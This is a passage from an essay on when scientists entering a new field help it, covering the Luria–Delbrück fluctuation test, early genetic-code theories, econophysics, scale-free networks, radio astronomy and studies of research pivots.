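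Luria and Delbrück (1943) found a way round this in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*. Luria had first tried to measure whether the proportion of resistant bacteria rose as a culture grew, as it should if they were mutants. His numbers varied so much from day to day that the attempt failed. In February 1943, at a faculty dance at Indiana University, he watched a colleague lose a string of dimes to a slot machine and then hit the jackpot. Luria realised that the variation he had been trying to remove could show whether the resistant bacteria were mutants.

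If the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, whatever happens to its relatives. The number of survivors in a culture then follows the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events such as radioactive decays. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, equals its mean.

Now suppose bacteria mutate at random while the culture is growing, before they meet any virus. A mutation in the last generation leaves one resistant bacterium, but a mutation ten generations earlier leaves about a thousand. Most cultures will contain few or no resistant bacteria, but a few cultures will contain very many.

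A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose a culture ends with N bacteria, and a bacterium has probability μ of mutating in one generation. There are N/2ᵏ bacteria k generations before the end, so the expected number of mutations in that generation is μN/2ᵏ. Each of those mutants has 2ᵏ descendants by the end.

- The contribution of that generation to the mean is μN/2ᵏ × 2ᵏ = μN, which is the same for every generation.
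- The number of mutations has a Poisson distribution, so its variance is also μN/2ᵏ. Multiplying a quantity by 2ᵏ multiplies its variance by (2ᵏ)², so the contribution to the variance is μN × 2ᵏ.

Adding up g generations gives

mean = gμN  and  variance = (2ᵍ − 1)μN

After only ten generations, the variance is about 100 times the mean. Luria and Delbrück did the equivalent calculation for continuous growth, and adjusted the result because a few dozen cultures will probably include no very early mutations.

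Luria grew sets of separate cultures, each from a few hundred bacteria at most, and spread samples from them on plates covered with virus. In one experiment the numbers of resistant colonies from 20 cultures were

1, 0, 3, 0, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 6, 107, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 64, 0, 35.

The mean number of survivors per culture was 11.35. If the virus had caused the resistance, the chance that a given culture had no survivors would have been e^(−11.35), or about one in 85,000, but 11 of the 20 cultures had none. To check that plating did not cause the variation, Luria also took repeated samples from a single culture, where both theories predict a variance close to the mean. The variances Luria and Delbrück reported for separate cultures already exclude the small part due to sampling.

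| What Luria plated | Mean | Variance | Variance ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 samples from one culture | 16.7 | 15 | 0.9 |
| 10 samples from another single culture | 51.4 | 27 | 0.5 |
| 20 separate cultures | 11.35 | 694 | 61 |
| 87 separate cultures | 28.6 | 6,431 | 225 |

The cultures with no resistant bacteria also reveal how often mutations happen. The number of mutations per culture, unlike the number of resistant bacteria, does follow the Poisson distribution. If the average is m, the share of cultures with no mutation is

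P₀ = e^(−m)

In the experiment with 87 cultures, Luria plated each culture whole, and 29 had no resistant bacteria. P₀ is therefore 29/87, or one third, and m = ln 3 = 1.10 mutations per culture. Each culture had grown to about 240 million bacteria, so there was roughly one mutation for every 220 million bacteria produced. A second estimate of the mutation rate, based on the average number of resistant bacteria, was about five times higher. Luria and Delbrück traced the gap to very large families of mutants, which raise the average without changing the number of cultures that have no mutants. Their theory accounted for the main pattern but predicted too few of these large families.

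It is unclear how much of this came from physics. A footnote to the paper credits Delbrück with the theory and Luria with the experiments. The question came from bacteriology, and the idea for the experiment came from Luria, who had qualified as a doctor. But according to Genes to Genomes' *Luria Delbruck jackpots and epiphanies*, Luria had also picked up some physics in Rome while specialising in radiology, and he read the Three-Man Paper there. The method was familiar to anyone who had counted radioactive decays, but bacteriologists had argued about resistance for two decades without using it. Luria and Delbrück thought that results which seemed irreproducible had held back quantitative work on bacterial variation. This is good evidence that outside training helped, though it need not have been training in physics, since biology had excellent statisticians of its own, such as Ronald Fisher.

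### Three ways to arrive at twenty

In 1953 Watson and Francis Crick, who had trained as a physicist, published the double-helix structure of DNA. DNA is a long chain carrying four kinds of chemical unit, called bases. Proteins are chains built from about 20 standard kinds of amino acid. The order of the bases had to determine the order of the amino acids, but no one yet knew how.

George Gamow, a physicist best known for his work on the Big Bang, was one of the first people to write to Watson and Crick. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* (Searls, 2010) describes how he turned the question of how DNA encodes proteins into a puzzle about translating a four-letter alphabet into a 20-letter one. Crick liked this formulation because it was "not cluttered up with a lot of unnecessary chemical details". Pairs of bases can specify only 4² = 16 amino acids, which is too few. Triplets give 4³ = 64, far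 more than necessary, so Gamow and others looked for a reason why 64 triplets should yield only 20 amino acids.

Gamow's own answer, from October 1953, was geometric. Stegmann (2016) describes it as the first model of protein synthesis based on the double helix, and chemists remember it as the diamond code. Gamow imagined amino acids fitting into diamond-shaped gaps along the helix. Each gap had one base at the top, one at the bottom and a bonded pair across the middle. DNA has only two kinds of bonded pair. If flipping the diamond over doesn't change which amino acid it fits, the top and bottom bases can combine in ten ways, four with identical bases and six with different ones. This gives 2 × 10 = 20 kinds of diamond.

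But neighbouring diamonds shared bases, so each amino acid would have limited which ones could come next. The protein sequences that biochemists were working out showed few if any such limits. By 1955 Gamow and the biologist Martynas Yčas had given up the overlap and proposed that the order of bases within a triplet does not matter. That leaves four combinations with three identical bases, twelve with exactly two identical bases and four with three different ones, which again makes 20.

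Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) reached the number by a third route in *Comma-less Codes*, a note they circulated among members of the RNA Tie Club, an informal group that Gamow had started. A cell reading a chain of bases in threes could start in the wrong place and misread everything after it. To solve this problem, they supposed that only some triplets stand for amino acids, and that these are chosen so that any message makes sense in only one reading frame. They then asked how many meaningful triplets such a code could have.

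1. A triplet of identical bases, such as AAA, must be nonsense. If it meant something, AAAAAA would be a legitimate message, and a cell could find the word AAA in it at every position. Removing the four triplets of this kind leaves 60.
2. The other 60 fall into groups of three, in which each triplet turns into the next when its first letter moves to the end: ABC, BCA and CAB. If ABC is a word, ABCABC is a legitimate message. It contains BCA and CAB out of frame, so both must be nonsense.
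3. Each group can therefore supply at most one word, and the maximum is (64 − 4)/3 = 20.

Crick and colleagues also showed that a code can reach this maximum. If the bases are numbered 1 to 4, one such code contains every triplet xyz in which x is smaller than y and y is at least as large as z. Two of these triplets have a middle letter of 2, six have 3 and twelve have 4, for a total of 20. When any two words are placed side by side as xyzXYZ, the out-of-frame triplet yzX can't be a word because y is never smaller than z, and zXY can't be one because X is always smaller than Y.

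The diamond code and the Gamow–Yčas code both produced the number 20 from incompatible assumptions, so the match with the 20 amino acids was weak evidence for any one code, though many people found it very persuasive. The target of 20 was also uncertain, because cells contain other amino acids. Searls notes that Gamow's first list of 20 included some wrong ones and left out some right ones.

Crick and colleagues were less convinced than some of their readers. They opened with Francis Bacon's warning that nature is subtler than argument, and ended by saying that the idea might conceivably have some biological importance, "but in any case it makes a nice problem". That remark is direct evidence, from the time, of their taste in problems. They also mentioned a duller possibility, which turned out to be essentially correct, that the cell starts at one end of the chain and takes the bases three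 at a time. They had no evidence for or against it and developed the other idea, which led to a theorem.

Choosing the comma-free code was defensible because it predicted a specific number of amino acids, and the alternative did not. Physicists did not do this work alone, since Leslie Orgel was a chemist and the note proposing the code came partly from Cambridge's department of theoretical chemistry.

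### An experiment with one repeated letter

Biochemists disproved the comma-free code five years later. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, at the US National Institutes of Health, were working with the contents of broken *E. coli* cells, which could still make protein in a test tube. Cells make protein by following instructions in RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA in which the base U replaces T. Sharrer recounts in *Nirenberg's Genetic Code Chart, 1961-66* that on 27 May 1961 Matthaei added an artificial RNA containing only U to 20 tubes, each with a different radioactive amino acid. Radioactivity turned up in the material from the phenylalanine tube.

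Nirenberg and Matthaei (1961), in *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. Coli*, used a message made only of U to produce an unnatural protein consisting of phenylalanine alone, so UUU must stand for phenylalanine. In a comma-free code, UUU is nonsense by the first step of the proof, and such a message should produce no protein. The result rules out comma-free codes of any word length, because none allows a word that repeats a single letter. By the later 1960s biochemists had found that 61 of the 64 triplets stand for amino acids and the other three mark the end of a protein. Most amino acids have several triplets, the untidiness that Gamow and Crick had tried to explain away.

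Formal reasoning was still useful. Also in 1961, Crick, the biologist Sydney Brenner and colleagues used phage mutants to show that cells read the code three bases at a time from a fixed starting point. Adding or removing one base scrambled everything after it, but adding three often restored the message.

The fluctuation test and the comma-free code both rest on short, elegant counting arguments of the kind physicists admire, but only the first was right. They also differed in how soon anyone could check them. Luria had his first results two days after he set up the experiment. The comma-free code went unrefuted for five years because testing it required a working extract of living cells, which took biochemists years of unglamorous work to develop. Theories in AI safety differ in the same way. Researchers can test a claim about an existing network within days, but may wait years to test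 one about systems nobody has built.

### What the phage group left out

Some phages lie dormant inside a bacterium instead of killing it immediately. The bacterium passes them on to its descendants, and they become active much later. Biologists call this lysogeny. According to a familiar story, Delbrück dismissed reports of it as the result of contaminated cultures.

The published evidence is less damning, because Luria and Delbrück's 1943 paper treated lysogeny as a real possibility. A bacterium that carries a dormant phage is immune to further attack by the same phage, so lysogeny could have explained the resistance they were studying. They looked for virus in pure cultures of the resistant bacteria, found none and concluded that the strains were non-lysogenic. Delbrück may have become more sceptical afterwards, but the evidence for that is largely other people's memories.

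The choice of phages probably mattered more than Delbrück's opinion of lysogeny. Working with a standard set, T1 to T7, made results comparable. But those phages all kill their hosts, so a laboratory that used only them would never encounter lysogeny, the dormant state that many other phages can enter inside a host.

The neglect of lysogeny, in which a virus lies dormant inside a bacterium, did not last long. André Lwoff, of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, met the phage group in 1946 and began studying lysogeny in about 1949. He sent his colleague Élie Wollman to Delbrück's laboratory, and many American phage researchers later worked in Paris. Lwoff's group found that ultraviolet light could activate the dormant viruses, and research into how a virus stays dormant helped François Jacob and Jacques Monod explain how cells switch genes on and off. Researchers trained in biology and medicine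 thus opened up one of the field's most important subjects by studying phages that Delbrück's group had left out.

The complaint that Delbrück neglected biochemistry is harder to assess, because he began his phage work with a biochemist and most published complaints are about molecular biologists in general. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, for example, joked that molecular biology was the practice of biochemistry without a licence. *“Molecular Biology”—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own* (Greslehner, 2023) traces the joke to him and Seymour Cohen.

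The early phage experiments could not show what genes are made of. They relied on counting clear spots and resistant colonies, which shows only how many phages or mutants there are and when they appeared. The main evidence came from chemical work. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues found that DNA could transfer a hereditary trait between bacteria, and by 1949 Chargaff had used chromatography, a method of separating chemicals, to show that DNA was varied enough to carry information. The phage group made its own decisive contribution in 1952, when Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used radioactive labels to follow a phage's DNA into the cell.

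Biochemists missed things too. According to Olby, most of them favoured the theory that a set of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, assembles each protein and determines its sequence. The rival theory was that a gene acts as a template. In 1953 two biochemists, Peter Campbell and Thomas Work, rejected the template theory partly because they thought the gene was essentially an abstract idea. That same year Watson and Crick wondered whether a cell could copy DNA without enzymes, an idea that Olby says no biochemist would have entertained.

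Both groups were partly wrong, since the sequence comes from a template and enzymes do the assembling. This is some of the best evidence in the episode that training matters, because people with different backgrounds worked on related problems at the same time and made errors that reflected their training. But people could still move beyond their training, as Mahlon Hoagland and Paul Zamecnik did when they went from supporting the enzyme theory to becoming leading contributors to the modern account.

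### The search for new laws

Delbrück hoped and expected that biologists would run into a paradox like the one about waves and particles, which might force scientists to accept principles as new as those of quantum mechanics. No such paradox appeared. As *Engineering and Science* reported when he won the Nobel Prize in 1969, conventional processes explained molecular genetics.

This hope may have been less common than later accounts suggest. Olby could identify only two molecular biologists who held it, Delbrück and his younger colleague Gunther Stent. It also conflated Bohr's suggestion that life be accepted as a basic fact with Schrödinger's expectation that new physical principles would explain it. Cozzoli, following the philosopher Daniel McKaughan, argues that Stent, Watson and others retrospectively attributed Schrödinger's expectation to Bohr.

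In the early 1950s Delbrück left phages to others and turned to *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows towards light. He hoped that it would do for the senses what phages had done for heredity, and Cozzoli adds that he was still looking for a biological form of complementarity. He spent about 25 years on it, in Chisholm's words "to little avail". Knorr Cetina's observations could not test whether researchers keep their habits when they change fields, but Delbrück did keep his. He again chose a very simple organism, gathered a group around it and taught a summer course. He eventually wrote that the question of complementarity was "a dead issue" in ordinary biochemistry and physiology, rather than redefining success to protect his original idea.

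The Italian physicist Mario Ageno, who had studied under Enrico Fermi, translated Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* into Italian in 1947 and spent the rest of his career trying to turn its questions into experiments. Like Delbrück, he worked on phages and looked for the simplest living system. Between 1970 and 1978 he studied the nucleic acids of phages from polluted water, but the results were so inconclusive that he never published them. Ageno blamed a lack of equipment, and he had started 20 years after Delbrück, when many of the easier discoveries had already been made. But he was also looking for a general theory of the living state, while Delbrück's successes came from specific questions that geneticists and bacteriologists already cared about. Careers like Ageno's rarely appear in histories of physicists' move into biology.

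Molecular biology never acquired the kind of central theory a physicist might have expected. The philosopher Richard Burian, whom Greslehner quotes, says it is "less like Newtonian mechanics than it is like auto mechanics". Molecular biologists share a large collection of techniques and detailed mechanisms, but these don't follow from a few basic laws.

### How historians divide the credit

Molecular biology's early researchers tended to give physics a great deal of credit. Luria wrote that Delbrück, more than anyone else, had guided molecular biologists to their discoveries. Stent traced the field mainly to the phage group. John Kendrew, who had determined the structure of the protein myoglobin, replied that it also grew out of the British laboratories that used X-rays to find the shapes of large molecules. The physicist Lawrence Bragg led that work, so physicists led both lines of research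 even in Kendrew's account.

Olby disputed the idea that most of the founders were physicists. He classified 11 of them by training.

| Training | Founders |
|---|---|
| Physics | Crick, Delbrück, Maurice Wilkins |
| Physics and chemistry | William Astbury, Rosalind Franklin, Linus Pauling |
| Chemistry | Perutz |
| Medicine | Luria |
| Biology | Jacob, Monod, Watson |

Only three of the 11 were purely physicists, but six had some training in physics, so the number of physicists depends on how one counts people with two subjects. It also depends on whom Olby chose to list. Grote, Onaga and colleagues (2021), in *The molecular vista*, emphasise a different group (Kendrew, Perutz, Fred Sanger, Pauling and Stent) and describe all five as chemists of some sort. They think historians need to reassess which physicists took part and what they did. Olby judged that X-ray crystallography was the most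 important contribution from physics, and that only physicists who immersed themselves in biology had a major influence.

Other historians have asked whether physics supplied prestige more than ideas. Keller (1990), in *Physics and the emergence of molecular biology*, described the relationship as political as well as intellectual. She concluded that Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* made no research suggestions that proved useful, and that later discoveries dissolved its central paradox. Lily Kay doubted that Schrödinger's code-script had much to do with the genetic code that biochemists eventually found, but thought the book had made biology respectable to physical scientists. Pnina Abir-Am called the episode imperialism, in which members of a high-status science used their instruments to take over a low-status one. Olby accepted that status played a part but doubted that the newcomers had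 worked without biological ideas, since they relied heavily on genetics and on methods from bacteriology and virology.

Funding is the most concrete rival explanation. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for Delbrück's move to Caltech and helped fund the fluctuation test. Warren Weaver, the mathematician who directed its natural sciences programme, introduced the term "molecular biology" in 1938 for the research he wanted to support, which would use the instruments of the physical sciences to study the finest details of living cells. His programme predated the phage group, so some of the physicists' apparent influence may have come from a funder who favoured their methods.

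But the foundation's funding does not predict which questions its grantees asked. It also supported Pauling, who was already at Caltech when Delbrück arrived. Pauling knew a great deal about chemical bonds and asked how proteins fold and how antibodies recognise their targets. Delbrück asked how a virus multiplies and answered by counting. The two men knew each other's work well enough to publish a paper together in 1940. Their different training explains their choices better than funding or access does, although Pauling had also studied physics and was already committed to a successful line of research.

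## What do other migrations show about when outsiders help?

People remember the physicists who moved into biology because some of them succeeded so well, so molecular biology is a poor guide on its own. Mathematicians and physicists also moved into economics, finance, the study of networks and astronomy, with more mixed results. To compare these cases, it helps to ask what the newcomers brought, what they ignored, how existing researchers responded, and what part of the newcomers' work lasted.

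### Mathematicians in economics

Since Léon Walras in the 1870s, economists had wondered whether one set of prices could balance supply and demand in every market at once. Gérard Debreu, who trained as a mathematician in Paris, had the methods to answer that question. In the 1950s he and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that such prices exist under certain idealised assumptions. They also proved that the resulting equilibrium is efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses. *The Pure and the Applied* (Weintraub and Mirowski, 1994) uses Debreu's career to show how economics took up the standards of Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians with a reputation for pursuing rigour at the expense of applications.

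The proofs left out how an economy would find these prices. In Walras's account, the price of a good rises while people want more of it than there is, and falls while they want less. If zᵢ is the demand for good i minus its supply, the rule is

dpᵢ/dt = zᵢ(p)

Ackerman (1999), in *Still Dead After All These Years*, cites an example that Herbert Scarf published in 1960, in which prices never settle. A standard version has three people and three goods. The first person owns one unit of good 1 and wants equal amounts of goods 1 and 2. The second owns a unit of good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and the third owns a unit of good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. The first person can afford p₁/(p₁ + p₂) of each good they want. Adding up everyone's demand for good 1 and subtracting the one unit available gives

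z₁ = p₃/(p₁ + p₃) − p₂/(p₁ + p₂)

The other two goods have matching formulas. If prices follow Walras's rule, p₁² + p₂² + p₃² and the product p₁p₂p₃ both stay constant. All three markets balance only when the three prices are equal, and for a given sum of squares, equal prices have the largest product. Prices that start out unequal have a smaller product, which can't grow, so they circle the equilibrium forever without reaching it.

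In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu himself showed that such behaviour is not exceptional. If every consumer is rational, total excess demand changes continuously with prices, depends only on relative prices, and has zero total value because people spend what they earn. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that rationality guarantees almost nothing else. With at least as many consumers as goods, nearly any pattern of price movements with these properties can occur in some economy, including cycles and chaos.

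In an economy with two goods, people want more of a good than exists when it is almost free and less than exists when it is very expensive. A continuous graph of excess demand against price must therefore cross zero somewhere, and that crossing is an equilibrium. But the graph can cross zero three or five times, in which case the economy has several equilibria and the theory doesn't determine which one it will reach.

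Later results ruled out some obvious ways around the problem. Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved that it remains even if all consumers have identical preferences and differ only in income. The mathematician Donald Saari showed that adding a single good can destabilise an economy in which every smaller set of goods is stable. A theorem about a toy model may therefore fail in a slightly larger one.

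Economists went on using general equilibrium anyway. Ackerman found it still spreading in trade theory, environmental economics and macroeconomics in 1999. One graduate textbook included a proof of the theorem, followed by a statement that economics, unlike physics, puts equilibrium at its centre. Düppe (2020) describes Debreu as silent about stability and dynamics, large questions that his own work had raised but also made harder to answer. Geanakoplos is much more favourable in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium*, where he describes Arrow and Debreu's techniques as still the most important in mathematical economics after 65 years.

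Debreu's training plausibly explains why he wanted a rigorous proof that an equilibrium exists, but the question came from economists, who had asked it for decades. The same standard of proof also revealed the theory's limits, which a less rigorous newcomer might never have found. However, a theorem about a model does little to dissuade people who find the model useful for other reasons.

### Physicists and markets

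*Econophysics* (Bouchaud, 2019) dates the physicists' entry into economics to a 1987 conference in Santa Fe, which Arrow organised with the physicists Philip Anderson and David Pines. By the mid-1990s physicists were publishing many papers on financial data. They were especially interested in extreme price changes, whose frequency the usual models underestimated. In a bell curve, a move of ten standard deviations is more than 10¹⁶ times rarer than a move of five. Bouchaud reports that large changes in several kinds of financial asset instead follow a power law with an exponent of about 3.5. Under that law, the larger move is only about 11 times rarer.

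The newcomers thought their main advantage was respect for data. An earlier review with the same short title, *Econophysics* (2011), argues that physicists have learned to distrust axioms and will amend or drop even a beautiful model if it disagrees with observation.

In 2006 four economists, Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod, questioned this picture in "Worrying Trends in Econophysics". They were sympathetic to the physicists, and two of them had written critiques of mainstream economics. They complained that econophysicists did not know the economics literature, resisted rigorous statistics, expected to find universal laws and used unsuitable models.

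Their main example was a family of models in which people exchange money as gas molecules exchange energy. Two people meet, one hands the other a random sum, and the total never changes. After many meetings, the share of people holding an amount m is proportional to e^(−m/T), where T is the average holding. The energies of gas molecules follow the same law. But the models leave out that banks create money when they lend and that most people earn money by producing something.

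The physicist Joseph McCauley replied for the other side in *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*. He agreed that assuming a fixed amount of money was generally useless, but noted that many research groups did not do so. He also agreed that statistical physicists often expected universal laws without good reason. McCauley reported that the exponents for large price changes range from about 2 to 7 depending on the market, but Bouchaud later described them as apparently universal. After thirty years of work, physicists had not settled this basic empirical question, in an area they considered their strength.

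McCauley rejected the advice to learn from economists. He thought the standard textbooks had no adequate empirical basis and that physicists were safer ignoring them, and he distrusted econometricians' habit of choosing a model before fitting it to the data. This defence is incomplete, since rejecting a bad theory of production doesn't supply a better one. McCauley also gave an example of physicists failing to meet their own standards, writing that supporters of one fashionable model had presented it for years without checking whether its equations were consistent with each other.

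Bouchaud, a physicist who co-founded an investment company, is unlikely to be biased against econophysics. He concluded that the field had produced many papers, perhaps few very good ones and too many very bad ones, and had had very little effect on mainstream economics. He partly blamed economists' insistence that people are rational and markets are efficient. He expected more from agent-based models, computer simulations of many interacting people and firms, which some economists and the Bank of England had taken up. He wanted universities to teach physics and economics together from an early stage.

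Mathematicians and physicists had far more influence inside banks, where people needed prices every day. In *Beware of Economists Bearing Greek Symbols* (2005), Emanuel Derman, a theoretical physicist who became a financial modeller, repeated the economist Andrew Lo's joke that three laws explain 99% of the data in physics, while in finance it takes more than 99 laws to explain about 3%.

Four years later, in the middle of the financial crisis, Derman and Wilmott (2009) warned colleagues in *The Financial Modelers' Manifesto* not to confuse a model with the world. They argued that physicists can repeat an experiment until it exposes a false law, but finance deals with what people think things are worth. They proposed an oath in which modellers would promise to make their assumptions explicit and never give users false comfort about a model's accuracy. Modellers still use much of the mathematics.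 According to Bouchaud, the most widely used model of prices is Brownian motion, the random walk physicists use to describe particles in a fluid, though it fails completely to describe extreme price movements.

### A universal law of networks

The physicist Albert-László Barabási began studying networks using a method he already knew. In an autobiographical chapter, Barabási (2026) recalls noticing that an algorithm for finding the best tree in a network was equivalent to a physicists' model of fluid moving through porous rock. This observation became his first network paper, submitted in February 1995. He worked through the standard mathematics textbook on random networks only afterwards.

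In 1999 Barabási and Réka Albert proposed a model of how networks grow. Each step adds one node, such as a web page, with m links to existing nodes. The chance that an existing node receives a link is proportional to the number of links it already has, a rule called preferential attachment. The model's consequences can be derived in a few lines.

1. After t steps there are about mt links. Each has two ends, so the nodes' link counts add up to about 2mt.
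2. A node with k links therefore gains, on average, m × k/(2mt) = k/(2t) links in the next step.
3. Solving dk/dt = k/(2t) for a node that joined at step s gives k = m√(t/s).
4. Nodes with more than k links are those that joined before step m²t/k², so they make up a share m²/k² of the network. The share with exactly k links then falls in proportion to 1/k³.

The result is a power law. Nodes with 2k links are eight times rarer than nodes with k links, whatever the value of k. Networks with this property are called scale-free because they have no typical number of links. Barabási and Albert saw power laws in three real networks and thought the pattern did not depend on the kind of system. In *Rare and everywhere*, Holme (2019) calls their paper one of the most influential and most controversial about networks, and credits it with helping to bring researchers from different backgrounds into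 a single field.

The central idea, preferential attachment, was much older. Hidalgo's *Disconnected, fragmented, or united* traces it to the statisticians John Willis and Udny Yule in 1922, and lists rediscoveries by Herbert Simon in 1955, the sociologist Robert Merton in 1968 and Derek de Solla Price in 1976. Price had already applied it to a network, the citations between scientific papers. Sociologists had studied social networks since the 1930s, as *The physics of networks* in Physics Today acknowledges.

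Some social scientists were annoyed. In *Isolated social networkers*, Hargittai (2005) welcomed the physicists' effort but complained that much of their work ignored decades of existing research. She reproduced a graph by the sociologist Linton Freeman that marked social network researchers and physicists in different colours, to show how separate the two groups were. The separation was not complete, since Duncan Watts, whose doctorate was in applied mechanics, became a sociology professor, and his *The "New" Science of Networks* related the new findings to the older ones.

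The disagreement was partly wounded pride, but the two groups had also chosen different problems. Preferential attachment could arise because popular people are easier to meet, because they are more useful to know, or because others imitate their friends. A physicist can explain the overall pattern without knowing which of these is the cause, but a sociologist who wants to know why people form ties has to find out.

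Twenty years after the original paper, Broido and Clauset (2019) thoroughly tested the universal claim in *Scale-free networks are rare*, using 928 sets of network data. For each set, they found the range of large link counts that best fitted a power law, tested whether a power law was plausible there, and compared it with four other distributions over the same range. This gave the power law an advantage, because the range was chosen to suit it. The categories in the table overlap.

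| Networks | No evidence of a power law | No alternative fits better | Power law is plausible | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 928 | 49% | 46% | 29% | 4% |
| Biological | 63% | 33% | 19% | 6% |
| Social | 50% | 41% | 48% | 0% |
| Technological | 8% | 90% | 42% | 1% |

A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the link count follows a bell curve, fitted at least as well as the power law in 88% of the networks. The theory also implies that, for the most typical scale-free networks, the spread of link counts should keep growing relative to the average as networks get larger, but Broido and Clauset found little sign of that. None of the social networks, the kind the physicists' critics knew best, were in the top category.

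There are reasonable objections to the test. Networks of fungi and slime moulds made up 28% of the collection, and nobody would expect them to be scale-free, though removing them raised the top category only from 4% to 5%. Many networks also have several link counts, such as incoming and outgoing links, and a growth process may produce a power law in only one. When Broido and Clauset required only one count to pass, the figure rose to 18%. In 2019, Ivan Voitalov and colleagues objected that real data should match a power law only approximately, and found that scale-free networks were not rare under a looser definition.

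Holme thought that clearer terms could resolve much of the dispute. As *Six Decades Post-Discovery of Taylor's Power Law* (2025) summarises the argument, it matters more whether a few nodes have vastly more links than the rest than whether the distribution passes a test for an exact power law. This is sensible, but it gives up the claim that made the 1999 paper exciting. Later work has not supported that claim in biology, either. Broido and Clauset's best biological examples were mainly metabolic networks, yet *Scarcity of scale-free topology is universal across biochemical networks* found a plausible power law in only 6% of the biochemical networks it tested. The lasting results are a useful simple model, the observation that link counts are often very unequal, and a field in which physicists and sociologists now sometimes cite each other.

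### How radio physicists became astronomers

Radio astronomy began in 1932, when Karl Jansky, an engineer looking for the cause of interference on telephone links, found that some of it came from the Milky Way. Professional astronomers ignored the discovery, according to the University of Sheffield's notes on *Radio astronomy*. Grote Reber, a radio engineer, followed it up with a dish he built in his own yard, and the American Institute of Physics describes him as the world's only radio astronomer for nearly a decade.

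The physicists from wartime radar brought better receivers and a way to measure positions. A telescope can't separate objects closer together than an angle of about λ/D, where λ is the wavelength and D is the telescope's width. At a wavelength of 1.4 metres, a dish 7 metres wide blurs together everything within about 11 degrees, more than 20 times the width of the full Moon. Combining the signals from two aerials 280 metres apart reduces the corresponding angle to about 0.3 degrees, and physicists can locate a bright source even more precisely than that.

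The physicists knew much less about what they were measuring. They at first called their sources "radio stars", though many turned out to be distant galaxies, and they could not find the distances with radio equipment. In 1951 Graham Smith, at Cambridge, measured an accurate position for a strong source called Cygnus A. Identifying the source required both his measurement and the large optical telescope at Palomar in California, which Walter Baade and Rudolph Minkowski used to show that it was a remote galaxy.

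The physicists also made a serious mistake. In 1955 Martin Ryle's group at Cambridge published a catalogue of 1,936 sources and used it to attack the steady-state theory, which held that the universe looks much the same at all times. If similar sources fill space evenly, a source's brightness S falls with the square of its distance. Sources brighter than S then lie within a distance proportional to S^(−1/2), and their number grows with the volume:

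N(>S) ∝ S^(−3/2)

The Cambridge catalogue had far too many faint sources for this, with an exponent closer to −3. But in 1957 Bernard Mills and Bruce Slee, who were surveying part of the same sky from Sydney with a different kind of instrument, reported that most of the sources in the two surveys didn't match. Cambridge's telescope had merged groups of faint sources into single brighter ones. In later surveys the excess of faint sources was much smaller, but still large enough to count against the steady-state theory.

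David Edge worked on the corrected Cambridge survey before he became a sociologist, and with Michael Mulkay he wrote a history of the British groups, *Astronomy Transformed* (1976). As the title suggests, the physicists' subject became part of astronomy and changed it. This happened more slowly in the United States, which had a huge radar programme but was weak in early radio astronomy. According to a review of *Cosmic Noise* in Physics Today, the historian Woodruff Sullivan suggests that this was because the military pushed researchers towards frequencies for which they lacked good instruments, and because American optical astronomers were reluctant to appreciate the radio work. The comparison suggests that skilled newcomers are not enough, though it can't separate the two causes.

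### What happens to researchers who change direction

Large statistical studies also cover ordinary changes of direction. Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far researchers moved from their previous work across millions of papers and patents. For papers, they counted how often each journal appeared in the references of a researcher's earlier work (a) and of the new paper (b), and calculated

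pivot = 1 − (a · b)/(|a||b|)

A pivot of 0 means a researcher cites the same mix of journals as before, and 1 means the old and new citations have no journals in common. If someone used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally, the pivot is 0.5.

The larger the pivot, the less influential the paper tended to be. Papers with the smallest pivots were roughly three times as likely as those with the largest to be among the top 5% by citations in their field and year. The pattern appeared in nearly every field and has grown stronger over the past five decades. Hill and colleagues also found it when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic drew people into new work, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because weaker researchers are more likely to change subject.

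*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who apply for a doctorate in a new discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions. A recommendation from someone who publishes in that discipline appeared to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage, though the study describes this evidence as only suggestive. Applicants who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to write exceptionally successful papers. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* found modest effects in both directions but no general bias among journals and reviewers against work that crosses disciplines. Prejudice at journals is therefore unlikely to explain the whole penalty for changing disciplines.

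Soviet mathematicians who emigrated after 1991 stayed in mathematics, so researchers can study how they affected the mathematicians already working in their new countries. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, NBER, 2012) reports that more than 1,000 left and about 30% of them settled in the United States. Because the emigrants were stronger in some areas of mathematics than in others, Borjas and Doran could compare Americans who worked in those areas with Americans who did not, before and after the arrivals.

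After Soviet mathematicians arrived, the Americans whose research overlapped most with theirs published less. More of these Americans moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing, and they became less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper. Borjas and Doran found that the Soviets' own papers made up for the lost output but did not greatly increase the total. A likely reason is that the number of posts and journal pages did not grow with the number of mathematicians.

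Neither kind of study can show whether a field learned something true or important. Citations measure attention, and Barabási and Albert's paper received an enormous amount of it for a claim that now looks much too broad. Averages also hide the rare move that starts a new field. A method that relies on references has a more awkward flaw, because it will count a physicist who writes about society but cites mostly physics journals as having hardly moved. Hill and colleagues' measure could therefore miss the newcomers who worried Hargittai, those who change subject without reading what others know about it.

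### What the better cases had in common

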